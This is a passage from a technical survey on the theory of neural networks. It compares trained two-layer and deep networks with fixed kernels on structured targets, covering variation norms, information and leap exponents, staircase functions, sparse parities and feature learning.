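Adding neurons to a network without raising their total weight doesn't make it easier to fit noise. Suppose we try to fit n random labels of +1 and −1. Every function in the class is a weighted sum of neurons with total weight at most D, so its correlation with the labels is at most D times that of the best single neuron. That neuron's correlation is only about 1/√n, so no function in the class has a correlation above about D/√n, however many neurons it uses.

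Ordinary weight decay controls the same quantity. A ReLU neuron's contribution stays the same if we multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide η by c. The sum of squares c²(‖w‖² + b²) + η²/c² is smallest when its two terms are equal, where it equals 2|η|√(‖w‖² + b²). Penalising squared weights is therefore equivalent to penalising the total output weight of the rescaled neurons.

For squared loss, *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) improved the rate to n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to a logarithmic factor, for n examples and d input variables. This is the minimax rate for targets with a variation norm of at most 1. The exponent is 0.8 for one variable and falls towards ½, rather than 0, as the number of variables grows. The network needs at least about n^(d/(2d+3)) neurons, which is 55 for ten variables and 10,000 examples,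 ignoring constants. Any larger number also works.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

Suppose the target is a single-index model, f∗(x) = g(a·x), where a is an unknown direction of length 1. If g has two derivatives, Bach writes it as

g(u) = g(−1) + (u + 1)g′(−1) + ∫ (u − b)₊ g″(b) db,

where b runs from −1 to 1 and (u − b)₊ means max(u − b, 0). The integral is an infinite sum of ReLU neurons, one for each position b, with output weight g″(b). A few more neurons supply the constant and linear terms. Apart from those terms, the variation norm of g is at most a constant times ∫|g″(b)| db.

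Replacing u by a·x turns each neuron (u − b)₊ into (a·x − b)₊, a neuron in d variables with the same output weight. The norm of the target is therefore no larger than the norm of its one-dimensional profile g, however many input variables there are. If the target depends only on s directions, its norm is no larger than that of the corresponding function of s variables.

This makes the network adaptive. With the variation norm limited to D, Bach's estimator learns faster whenever the target has one of these structures, although D must still suit the target. The table shows his bounds and the number of examples they imply for 100 variables, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds hold for any loss with a bounded slope, so the rates are slower than those for squared loss.

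| Target | Bound on excess risk | Examples for an excess risk of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron | d^(1/2) n^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Lipschitz function of one direction | d^(1/2) n^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Lipschitz function of two directions | d^(1/2) n^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Lipschitz function of five directions | d^(1/2) n^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/(d+3)) | 10¹⁰³ |

For a network, the curse of dimensionality depends on the number of relevant directions, not the number of variables. It is still severe with five relevant directions, though the estimates of how many examples are needed are upper bounds, and the best-fitting network may need fewer.

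If the target depends on only a few of the original variables, Bach can also reduce the factor √d by limiting the sum of each neuron's absolute input weights instead of the sum of their squares. This favours neurons that ignore most variables. For one neuron and a million variables, k of them relevant, the factor falls from 1,000 to about √(k ln d) ≈ 4√k.

### Why fixed neurons cannot do the same

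We can also build a kernel from these neurons by drawing infinitely many at random from a fixed distribution, leaving them unchanged, and fitting only their output weights with a squared penalty. If p(v) is the output weight for neurons with parameters v, the variation norm corresponds to the average of |p(v)| over the distribution, and the squared RKHS norm corresponds to the average of p(v)².

To approximate one neuron in direction *a*, we can put all the weight on the random neurons that point roughly that way, which make up a share q of the total. The total weight must be 1, so the weight p on these neurons must be 1/q. The average of |p| is then q × 1/q = 1, but the average of p² is q × 1/q² = 1/q. With 100 variables, only about one random direction in 10¹⁶ lies within 45 degrees of *a*, so the squared RKHS norm would be about 10¹⁶. The norm grows without limit as the chosen neurons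 get closer to *a*. Bach notes that a single ReLU neuron does not, in general, belong to this RKHS.

The kernel can still approximate parts of the neuron by combining other directions. For example, it learns the linear part from about d examples, but the polynomial-degree limit described earlier then applies. Bach also shows that some profiles g with nearly d/2 derivatives produce targets outside the RKHS, even though those targets vary in only one direction.

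Barron's *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993) showed that other fixed functions have the same difficulty. He considered target functions of d variables whose Fourier transform f̂ satisfies ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω ≤ C, which limits their high-frequency content. With m neurons adapted to the target, the squared approximation error is at most of order 1/m. With any m basis functions chosen in advance, the worst-case squared error is at least of order m^(−2/d). For ten variables and a squared error of 0.01, these rates give about 100 adapted neurons or 10¹⁰ fixed functions, ignoring constants.

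The upper bound follows from random sampling. A target with a limited norm is a weighted average of neurons, so we can approximate it by drawing m neurons independently, with probabilities given by those weights, and averaging them. The squared error shrinks like 1/m. These probabilities depend on the target, whereas the random neurons behind a kernel come from a distribution chosen before seeing the target.

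The lower bound follows from counting waves. If the inputs fill a cube evenly, there are about r^d orthogonal waves with frequencies up to r, ignoring constants that depend on d. Scaling each wave to a height of 1/r keeps its slope bounded. If m basis functions are chosen, half as many as there are waves, they can capture at most half of the waves' total squared size. At least one wave then leaves a squared error of order 1/r², which is of order m^(−2/d) because m is about r^d.

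The same waves limit every linear estimator, including KRR with any kernel. To reproduce most of the waves, the estimator has to keep about r^d components, and label noise of variance σ² adds about σ²/n for each. Otherwise it misses a wave with a squared height of about 1/r². The two errors have the same order when r is about n^(1/(d+2)), so the worst-case excess risk is at least of order

n^(−2/(d+2)).

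This is the minimax rate for arbitrary Lipschitz targets, even though each of these waves varies in only one direction. A linear estimator therefore cannot achieve a better exponent for targets of the form g(a·x) unless it is given the direction *a*.

This argument also applies to the variation norm. A wave of frequency r has a norm of about r² times its height, so we reduce the heights to 1/r². Linear estimators then have a worst-case risk of at least about n^(−4/(d+4)). For ten variables and an excess risk of 0.01, they need at least 10⁷ examples, while Yang and Zhou's rate implies about 3,500 for the best-fitting network.

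*A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks* (2021) makes a similar comparison for targets that are themselves two-layer networks. Networks can approximate some of these targets efficiently when the linear method cannot, even with the best possible fixed features.

Many papers use the name Barron space for the set of functions with a finite variation norm or a closely related norm. *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) points out that this space is much larger than the RKHS of a single kernel. Every distribution over neurons defines its own kernel and RKHS, and *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (2024) describes Barron space as the union of all these RKHSs. A function's Barron norm is the smallest of its norms in the RKHSs that contain it. A network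 with a limited variation norm therefore resembles a kernel method whose kernel is selected using the labels.

In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) tested a target that was the product of four out of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. The NTK treats all 27,405 possible products of four inputs alike, so with n examples its learnability for the right one is at most n/27,405. This implies an error of at least 0.40 with 10,000 examples. The kernel's measured error was 1.01, no better than always predicting zero, while a trained two-layer network with 512 neurons had an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. With products of three inputs, of which there are only 4,060, the kernel's error fell to 0.76 after 5,000 examples.

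### What depth adds

A target can depend on every input and vary in many directions, yet still have a simple structure. Suppose it combines 100 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes 99 functions of two variables, arranged in seven levels. Schmidt-Hieber (2017) proved in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* that deep ReLU networks with few non-zero weights reach the minimax rate for such compositional targets, up to logarithmic factors.

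If the 99 functions are Lipschitz, the rate is about n^(−1/2), the same as for a single Lipschitz function of two variables. Errors pass up the tree, but they grow by at most a constant factor at each level because the functions are Lipschitz.

For 100 variables without this structure, the minimax rate is n^(−2/102). Ignoring constants, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 then takes 10¹⁰² examples, compared with 10⁴ for the compositional target. The constants include a factor for the number of functions in the tree, but the rate depends only on the function that is hardest to estimate.

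Linear estimators cannot use this structure. Each function in the tree may be a weighted sum of its two inputs, so the tree can compute a·x for any direction *a* and then apply a function g at the top. The class therefore contains all the waves of height 1/r used above, so no linear estimator has a worst-case rate better than n^(−2/102). Schmidt-Hieber also proved that wavelet estimators, which add up localised waves, are suboptimal on compositional targets. Some wavelet estimators are non-linear, so non-linearity alone does not let a method use this structure.

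The theorem does not describe networks as people usually train them. It assumes that someone has chosen a suitable depth and number of non-zero weights, and that the network comes close to the best possible fit. Nobody observes the intermediate values in the tree, so training would have to work out all 99 functions from the final labels. Yang and Zhou add that such analyses need networks with fewer parameters than examples, but practical networks often have many more.

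Depth can also help with a single input variable. Ganguli and Constantinescu start with a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Applying it L times produces a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks, using L layers of two neurons each. They prove that the best method for networks with weights of this size needs at most about L⁴ examples, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy.

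They say the NTK needs at least 4^L examples, but their proof applies a worst-case bound for all functions with a given RKHS norm to this one target. The law on learnability gives a safer figure, on the order of 2^L examples. About 2^L waves have frequencies no higher than the sawtooth's main frequency, and the kernel learns lower-frequency waves first, so the main component's learnability from n examples is at most about n/2^L. That number of examples is still exponential in depth, but 2^L overtakes L⁴ only when L exceeds 16.

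The sawtooth also shows that we can infer little about training from such a theorem. When the sawtooth repeated about five or more times, every network that Ganguli and Constantinescu trained ended up predicting the target's average, despite changes to the width, depth, activation function and optimiser.

The variation norm describes networks with one hidden layer, but there is no equally complete description for deeper ones. Parhi and Ongie note that weight decay also defines a measure of complexity for deep networks, but nobody has characterised it. They leave open whether the functions for which this measure is finite form a linear space.

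### Locality and invariance

Some structure can be built into the network's architecture instead of learned from the labels. A convolutional network's small filters favour targets built from groups of nearby pixels, an assumption called locality. Using the same filters everywhere and pooling the results adds shift invariance, the assumption that the answer does not change when the whole image moves.

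We can compare how much these assumptions help by counting the coefficients that a method has to determine. The table gives these counts for a target that is a sum of cubic terms, such as x₁x₂x₅, in 1,000 variables arranged in a circle.

| Assumption | Unknown coefficients |
|---|---|
| None | 167,167,000 |
| Shift invariance | 167,167 |
| Locality (each term fits within ten neighbouring variables) | 55,000 |
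| Both | 55 |

Shift invariance groups each term with its 1,000 shifted copies, so it reduces the number of coefficients by a factor of 1,000 whatever the degree. The reduction from locality grows with the degree. For terms of degree five, shift invariance alone would leave about 8 billion coefficients, and locality alone 715,000.

A fixed kernel can make both assumptions, because neither depends on the labels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks, which are kernel methods, can escape the curse of dimensionality when the target is local. They adapt to the target's spatial scale, so the number of pixels in the relevant patches matters more than the number in the image. This helps explain why convolutional kernels do much better than fully connected ones on CIFAR-10 (see the second section).

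Convolutional kernels get much of the benefit that networks get from locality and, with pooling, from shift invariance, but they do not learn which patterns matter within a patch. A patch of three by three colour pixels contains 27 numbers. If the label depends on a single edge, a network can align a filter with that edge, while a kernel with no preferred direction among the 27 numbers has to learn how the label varies with all of them.

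Locality also differs from composition. In the tree of 100 inputs, each function combines only two values, but the top one depends indirectly on every input. The target need not be a sum of functions of small patches, so a kernel designed for such sums may not be able to learn it.

### Where the advantage ends

Smoothness alone gives the network no advantage over a fixed kernel. Yang and Zhou show that a target with more than (d+3)/2 derivatives has a finite variation norm. Bach proves that almost the same condition places a target in the RKHS of fixed random ReLU neurons. Both conditions require more derivatives as the dimension grows, as does the condition for belonging to a Sobolev RKHS. For less smooth targets, Yang and Zhou's estimator attains Stone's minimax rate, which is still subject to the curse of dimensionality.

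Kernels can do better than networks on smooth targets. Ganguli and Constantinescu compared the NTK with a two-layer network of 2,048 neurons on cosine waves of one variable, with up to five half-periods on the unit interval. With 50 examples the two methods performed similarly, though the network did better on the slowest wave. With 5,000 examples both errors were tiny, but the kernel's was smaller, at about 10⁻¹¹ compared with about 10⁻⁷ for the network.

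Computation is a more serious limitation. Bach describes a method that builds the network one neuron at a time, each time adding the neuron that correlates best with the current errors. For squared loss, the empirical risk after t steps is within order D²/t of the minimum. But finding the best ReLU neuron, or even one within a constant factor of the best, is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for either task would also give efficient algorithms for a large family of problems believed to have none.

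Bach considered two ways around this. One is to draw many random neurons and limit the total output weight, but in general the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with d. The other is to replace the search with an easier convex problem. The versions he tried run efficiently, but their guarantees require exponentially many examples. He left open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve his error bounds.

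Probably no efficient algorithm can achieve Bach's bounds for every target in the full class. One such target is the parity of an unknown subset of d binary digits, learned from examples with some labels flipped at random. The network for parity in the third section, restricted to that subset, has a variation norm of at most about d² once we scale the inputs, so by Bach's bound the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with d. But cryptographers have long assumed that no efficient algorithm can learn such noisy parities. An algorithm that achieved the bounds efficiently for every target would disprove that assumption.

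Later work has therefore relied on infinite limits, heavier computation or smaller function classes. Bach's 2026 notes describe a 2018 result by Chizat and Bach on networks with infinitely many neurons. If the initial weights cover all directions and gradient descent with very small steps converges, it does so at a global minimum, but the result does not establish how many neurons or steps a finite network needs. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a convex algorithm, but the problem it solves is very high-dimensional. The paper concludes that optimisation over Barron space is "quite difficult" and that the space may be too large.

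*Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* uses a smaller space, in which the distribution of neurons has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most M from a reference distribution. It trains the network by gradient descent with added noise. If the norm stays bounded, on the order of M examples are enough. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of examples that any linear estimator needs.

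In the earlier example with 100 variables, moving all the neurons to within 45 degrees of *a* multiplied the squared RKHS norm by about 10¹⁶. The same change gives a divergence of only ln(10¹⁶), or about 37. The sample bound can therefore stay small even when the neurons have to turn far, but it does not limit the training time needed to turn them.

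## Does gradient descent find that structure?

The advantages in the previous section apply to the best-fitting network, and finding that network can be NP-hard. Gradient descent starts from random neurons and can turn them towards the relevant directions only if the gradient points that way. For Gaussian inputs, we can calculate how strongly the gradient points in those directions. The number of examples needed depends on details of the target that hardly affect its variation norm.

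### The first gradient step

Suppose the inputs are d independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is a single-index model, f∗(x) = g(a·x), with an unknown direction *a* of length 1. A hidden neuron starts with random weights w, also of length 1, and an output weight η. The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the network's output is zero. One gradient step of size δ on n examples then adds

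(2δη/n) Σᵢ yᵢσ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ

to w. With unlimited data, the average of yσ′(w·x)x has one part along w, which only rescales the neuron, and one part along *a*, which turns it. The second part has size E[g′(a·x)σ′(w·x)]. To calculate it, we expand g and σ in Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. Let c_k and μ_k be the coefficients of g and σ on the polynomial of degree k, scaled to an average square of one, and let m = w·a. The size is then

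c₁μ₁ + 2c₂μ₂m + 3c₃μ₃m² + …

Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, so m starts at about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. The first non-zero term therefore dominates. Leaving constants aside, the pull towards *a* is about 1 for g(z) = z, 0.03 for z² − 1 and 0.001 for z³ − 3z. (The activation function needs a term of the same degree. A ReLU without a bias has no cubic term, but shifting it by a bias supplies one.)

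Sampling error can obscure this pull. With n examples, the average is off by about 1/√n in each of d directions, so the total error has length about √(d/n). If the first non-zero term has degree k, the pull is about d^(−(k−1)/2), which matches the error only when n is about d^k. *Statistical Physics of two-layer neural networks* (Loureiro, 2025) gives a theorem confirming this scaling. If n is smaller than d^k by any fixed power of d, almost none of the neurons gain a noticeable correlation with the target's directions.

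One step also finds at most one direction from order d examples, even if the target depends on several. Loureiro shows that when the width and the number of examples are both proportional to d, the network can fit non-linear functions of that direction but only linear functions of the others, even after ridge regression has fitted the output weights. For the target x₁³ + x₂x₃, the step can find x₁, but the error cannot fall below 1, the average square of x₂x₃. In the directions it missed, the network has the same polynomial-degree limit as a kernel.

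### From one step to many

Taking many small steps requires fewer examples than taking one large step. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analysed a single neuron whose activation function is g, so that only the direction is unknown. They used one-pass SGD, which takes one step on each example and then discards it, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

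Their central quantity is the information exponent. For Gaussian inputs, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which g has a non-zero Hermite coefficient. While m is small, each step changes it on average by

(δ/d) × constant × m^(k−1),

where δ/d is now the step size. For k ≥ 3, growing from 1/√d to a constant size takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps. Large steps would be quicker, but they also add more noise. After T steps the accumulated noise in m is about δ√T/d, and it must stay below the starting value of 1/√d, so δ can be at most about √(d/T). Putting this into T = d^(k/2)/δ gives

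T = d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this is the right order, up to a factor of (log d)². For k = 1 the number of examples is of order d, and for k = 2 it lies between d log d and d (log d)².

The table compares these counts for d = 1,000, without constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for a rotation-invariant kernel.

| g(z) | Information exponent | One large step | One-pass SGD | Fixed kernel |
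|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 10³ | 10³ | 10³ |
| z³ | 1 | 10³ | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| z² | 2 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |

The cubic z³ is the sum of z³ − 3z and a linear part, 3z. The linear part lets gradient descent turn the neuron towards *a*, and the neuron can then fit the cubic part with few further examples. The linear part doesn't help a fixed kernel fit the cubic part in this way.

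Gradient descent uses almost all the data to search for the direction. Once m reaches a constant size, order d more examples bring it close to 1, whatever the information exponent. In simulations with 3,000 variables, neurons that started at m = 0.5 converged quickly for both z² and z³ − 3z. Neurons that started at random spent most of the run near m = 0, even with 90 million examples available for the cubic.

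These results assume that the neuron has a suitable activation function. If the activation is linear and the target is z² − 1, the average loss is the same whichever direction the neuron's weights point, so their direction changes at random during training. A wide network with a varied set of neurons is less vulnerable to this problem.

### Staircases and leaps

The same effect, in which an easy part of the target opens the way to a hard part, occurs when a target depends on several variables. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of d inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

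x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions depend on three variables, whose positions among the d inputs are unknown. Gradient descent's pull on a neuron's weight wⱼ is the average of yσ′(w·x)xⱼ. For the first function, the term x₁ gives w₁ a pull of constant size, x₁x₂ gives w₂ a pull proportional to w₁, and x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a pull proportional to w₁w₂. With d = 1,000, the pulls on w₂ and w₃ start at about 0.03 and 0.001. But w₁ soon grows to a constant size, so the pull on w₂ does too. Once w₂ has grown, the pull on w₃ also reaches a constant size.

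When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two weights. All three gradients start at about 0.001, and no weight can grow first and increase the gradients on the other two.

A function has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each one adds at most one new variable. Abbe and colleagues studied wide two-layer networks in the rich regime and proved that this property is necessary for learning from order d examples. It is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions include some symmetric functions for which training stalls.

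With Gaussian inputs, the steps of a staircase need not line up with the original variables. Loureiro's example is

z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂².

The first step finds the direction z₁ + z₂. The quadratic part equals (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), which is linear in z₁ − z₂ once z₁ + z₂ is known. A second step on order d new examples finds the direction z₁ − z₂ too.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extends this to targets with larger gaps. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any of its products adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last product adds four new variables. With Gaussian inputs, a Hermite polynomial of degree k in one new variable counts as k new variables, so for a single-index model with a known axis the leap equals the information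 exponent.

They conjecture that, for nearly all functions of a fixed number of variables, one-pass SGD needs about d^(L−1) examples to learn a target of leap L, or d examples if L is 1. They also prove that any linear estimator needs on the order of d^D examples, where D is the target's degree. This bound holds for every kernel chosen in advance, including those that are not rotation-invariant. The table again takes d = 1,000 and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

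| Target | Leap | One-pass SGD | Any fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the product of six variables makes the target more complicated but reduces the number of examples SGD needs by a factor of a billion, while the number the kernel needs stays the same.

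The proof covers only part of the conjecture. It applies to certain polynomials of Gaussian variables and a two-layer network with a smooth activation function. In the proof, training fits the hidden weights first and then the output weights, and a rule limits the size of the hidden weights. Ordinary training behaved similarly in an experiment with 100 inputs and 300 neurons. The target had products of one, five, nine and 14 variables, each including all the variables in the one before. The test error stayed flat for long periods and fell abruptly each time the network learned the next product.

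### Using the same data twice

One-pass SGD is easy to analyse because every gradient uses fresh data. In practice, people train on the same examples many times, which can avoid much of the need for extra examples when the information exponent is high.

The target y = z³ − 3z, where z = a·x, has information exponent 3. The average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so the labels have no linear correlation with the hidden direction *a*. But the average of y³z is 324, so a method that could cube the labels would find *a* as easily as if the target were linear.

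Two steps on the same example have this effect. The first step moves w along x by an amount proportional to yσ′(w·x). If the step is large enough, the neuron's input on that example changes from w·x to

w·x + c y σ′(w·x),

for some constant c. The second gradient contains y times the slope of σ at this new point. Expanding it in powers of c gives terms in y², y³ and so on, and the term in y³ has a pull towards *a* of constant size. On a fresh example the shift would have nothing to do with the new label, so these terms would not appear.

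*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi and colleagues, 2024) proves that two passes over one batch are enough to find directions for a much broader class of targets than staircases. According to Loureiro, two steps on order d examples are enough for z³ − 3z. With d = 1,000, this reduces the number of examples needed from about a million to about a thousand. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that using each example twice in SGD is enough to produce this effect.

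Symmetric targets remain slower to learn. If g is even, like z², every power of y is also even in z, and none of them correlates with z. The pull is then at best proportional to m and starts at about 0.03, so the neuron takes more steps to move away from its starting point.

The training procedure is therefore the reason one-pass SGD needed so many examples to learn z³ − 3z, which is not an especially hard target. One-pass SGD learns only from averages of the form E[yφ(x)], which theorists call correlational statistical queries. Loureiro cites a lower bound of d^(k/2) examples for methods of this type on a single-index model with information exponent k. That is about 32,000 examples for k = 3 and d = 1,000. A version of one-pass SGD with a smoothed loss attains this bound, so ordinary one-pass SGD needs more examples than the best method of this type.

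Methods that can use E[ψ(x, y)] for any function ψ have a weaker limit, which depends on the generative exponent. This is the lowest information exponent obtainable by transforming the label. For z³ − 3z, cubing the label lowers the information exponent to 1, so the generative exponent is 1.

### What stays hard

Transforming the label does not help when the label has only two values. If y is +1 or −1, then y² = 1 and y³ = y, so any function ψ(x, y) has the form A(x) + yB(x). The first term contains no information about the target, and the second is still a correlational query.

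The product x₁x₂x₃ of balanced ±1 inputs is such a case. It is a sparse parity, meaning the parity of a few unknown digits out of many. If the inputs are Gaussian, the square of x₁x₂x₃ tends to be large when x₁² is large, so the square can be used to find the relevant variables. With ±1 inputs, the square is always 1 and can't be used this way.

Repeated passes over the data may still reduce the number of examples needed to learn sparse parities. Abbe and colleagues (2023) conjecture that about d^(L/2) examples are enough for a target of leap L ≥ 2 if training can reuse them. For x₁x₂x₃ with d = 1,000, this would be about 32,000 examples instead of a million.

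Even that is far more data than the problem strictly requires. There are about 166 million ways to choose three variables from 1,000. With noiseless labels, a wrong choice fits 40 examples with probability 2^(−40), so 40 examples almost certainly rule out every choice but the right one. The difficulty is searching through the choices. For a parity of ten of the 1,000 variables, about 100 examples would identify the right subset, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ subsets to check.

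Gaussian elimination can solve a noiseless parity from little more than 1,000 examples, because each label gives an exact equation. A small amount of label noise ruins this method. Gradient descent relies on averages over examples, which tolerate noise but contain hardly any signal about the parity. Abbe and colleagues (2023) prove that any algorithm using noisy correlational queries needs on the order of d^L queries to learn a target of leap L on d inputs of ±1. For a parity of ten digits out of 1,000, L is 10, so this is about 10³⁰ queries.

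Networks therefore cannot learn every target that depends on only a few variables. Their success on real problems suggests that those problems usually contain simpler clues to the relevant features, as staircase functions do.

### How much depends on the inputs?

The counts above are sensitive to the distribution of the inputs. Suppose each digit in the parity example is +1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%, so that its mean is 0.5. The covariance between x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ is then

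0.5² − 0.5⁴ = 0.19,

where for balanced digits it was zero. A few hundred examples would be enough to pick out the three relevant variables from 1,000 by their correlation with the label. The high cost of this parity comes from inputs that are perfectly balanced and independent, which real data rarely are.

The theorems may therefore make training look harder than it is in practice. They may also exaggerate the advantage of networks over kernels, because they assume Gaussian inputs with equal variances, whereas the unequal variances in photographs help a fixed kernel.

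Most of the results also concern networks with one hidden layer and a number of relevant directions that stays fixed as d grows. Simon and colleagues conclude that each solvable model of this kind captures only part of how non-linear networks learn. Two other models include features of real data that Gaussian single-index targets lack: relevant patterns that change position, and patterns built from smaller patterns.

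### A small signal in a noisy image

An object's position varies between photographs, so no fixed set of pixels determines the label. Karp, Winston and colleagues model this in *Local Signal Adaptivity* (2021) with an image of k + 1 patches. One patch, in an arbitrary position, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The other k patches contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of (log k)/√k in each coordinate.

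A linear filter could compare every patch with the pattern and add up the results. For k = 1,000, the signal patch contributes +1 or −1, while the noise patches together contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of 6.9, so the total would have the wrong sign about 44% of the time, even if the filter matched the pattern perfectly.

But the noise in each patch is small, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the network ignores every response between −0.8 and 0.8, only about one noise patch in 4,000 gets through, and the signal remains. Two ReLUs with a suitable bias can apply this threshold. Karp and colleagues proved that SGD on a small convolutional network learns both the pattern and the threshold, and reaches an error of at most 1% from a number of examples polynomial in k. The filter first turns towards the pattern, and then the bias shifts until it removes most of the noise.

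They proved that, at a particular noise level, the NTK of a finite network with a fixed number of channels gets at least 10% of cases wrong, even with the best possible coefficients. The kernel might solve the problem with more channels, and the theorem doesn't establish how many examples it would need.

Experiments support the idea more broadly. Karp and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to a quarter of their area, placed them on larger backgrounds and varied the background's brightness or strength. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each method kept at the strongest setting.

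| Task and background | Trained network | Finite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, photographs of plants | 99% | 70% |
| Four vehicle classes, images of animals | 97% | 76% |
| Animal or vehicle, photographs of plants | 99.8% | 93% |
| Animal or vehicle, Gaussian noise | 97% | 86% |

On handwritten digits, the network and its NTK were about equally accurate without noise, and the kernel again lost more accuracy as the noise increased. Making the finite network behind the kernel up to 100 times wider did not prevent this, nor did using the infinite-width NTK on a subset of 20,000 images, so the loss is not just a result of too few channels. These images are still artificial, however.

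### Patterns built from smaller patterns

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) studies a model of hierarchical data called the random hierarchy model. A class label expands into s symbols, each of which expands into s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The learner sees only the class and the bottom row, which has s^L symbols. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol has m alternative expansions, or synonyms, drawn at random when the model is set up. Swapping one synonym for another never changes the class.

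With s = 2, L = 4, v = m = 8 and eight classes, an input has 16 symbols. Producing it takes 15 choices among eight synonyms, so each class contains 8¹⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, different inputs. A learner that never discovers the synonyms must be trained on a substantial share of these, so the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the input.

A deep learner can start with neighbouring pairs in the bottom row. Two synonymous pairs occur equally often with each class, whereas unrelated pairs usually do not. After grouping the synonyms, the learner can replace each pair with one symbol and repeat the process on a row half as long. The differences in frequency are small, because each level of random synonyms reduces their square by a factor of about m. Detecting them at the bottom takes roughly

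(number of classes) × m^L

examples, or 8 × 8⁴ = 32,768 here. Since the input length is 2^L, this equals eight times the cube of the length. The count is polynomial in the length, so the deep learner avoids the curse of dimensionality.

Petrini found that deep networks learn the synonyms layer by layer, while shallow ones do not. This addresses a question that the theorem on compositional targets in the previous section left open, which is whether training can find the intermediate symbols. It can here because pairs in the bottom row correlate with the class. A parity of 16 digits is also a tree, in which each node multiplies two values, but no pair at the bottom correlates with the label, so depth alone would not make that target easy to learn.

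Favero extends the analysis to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. For data from similar random grammars, the number of examples these models need also grows polynomially with the dimension. The theory predicts that the high-level content of the generated data changes abruptly once the noise passes a certain level. Favero observed this change in experiments on images and text, which suggests that real data have some hierarchy of this kind, but does not show that their rules are as easy to discover as random ones.

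### When learning features makes predictions worse

Feature learning can increase the test error of fully connected networks on images. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 in both the lazy and the rich regime. Lazy training gave lower test error on all three. They averaged the rich networks' predictions over many random starts, so the extra variance of a single network does not explain the difference.

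They attribute the problem to sparsity. A rich network that fits n examples with the smallest total weight needs at most about n distinct neurons, however wide it is, so its prediction has a limited number of sharp bends. This suits a target that varies in a few directions, but a target that varies smoothly in all directions needs a continuous spread of neurons, which a lazy network retains from its random initialisation.

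To measure the effect, they considered noiseless random targets of different smoothness on a sphere in d dimensions. If the target is smooth enough, the error falls as n^(−r), with

r = (2d)/(d − 1) for the NTK and r = (d + 2)/(d − 1) for rich training.

For d = 5, the exponents are 2.5 and 1.75, so reducing the error by a factor of 10,000 takes about 40 times as many examples in lazy training and about 190 times as many in rich training. For rougher targets, the exponents are equal. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations matched its predictions.

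To extend the explanation from random functions on a sphere to photographs, Petrini and colleagues looked for directions in which image labels vary smoothly. Slight warping is a natural candidate, because it changes many pixels but not the object. They compared how much each network's output changed when they warped an image and when they added random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, the lazy networks were less sensitive to warping, relative to noise. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because they did not alter the sensitivity separately and measure the effect on accuracy.

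Petrini concludes that a kernel may be the better choice when a network's architecture does not suit the task. Learning sparse features makes fully connected networks more sensitive to warping but convolutional networks less sensitive, and the least sensitive convolutional networks tend to be the most accurate. Pooling does not seem to explain the reduced sensitivity, because many of the best architectures have little or no pooling and are sensitive to warping before training. Petrini and colleagues leave open why sparse features have opposite effects in the two kinds of network.

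## Does the gap close when other methods are given learned features?

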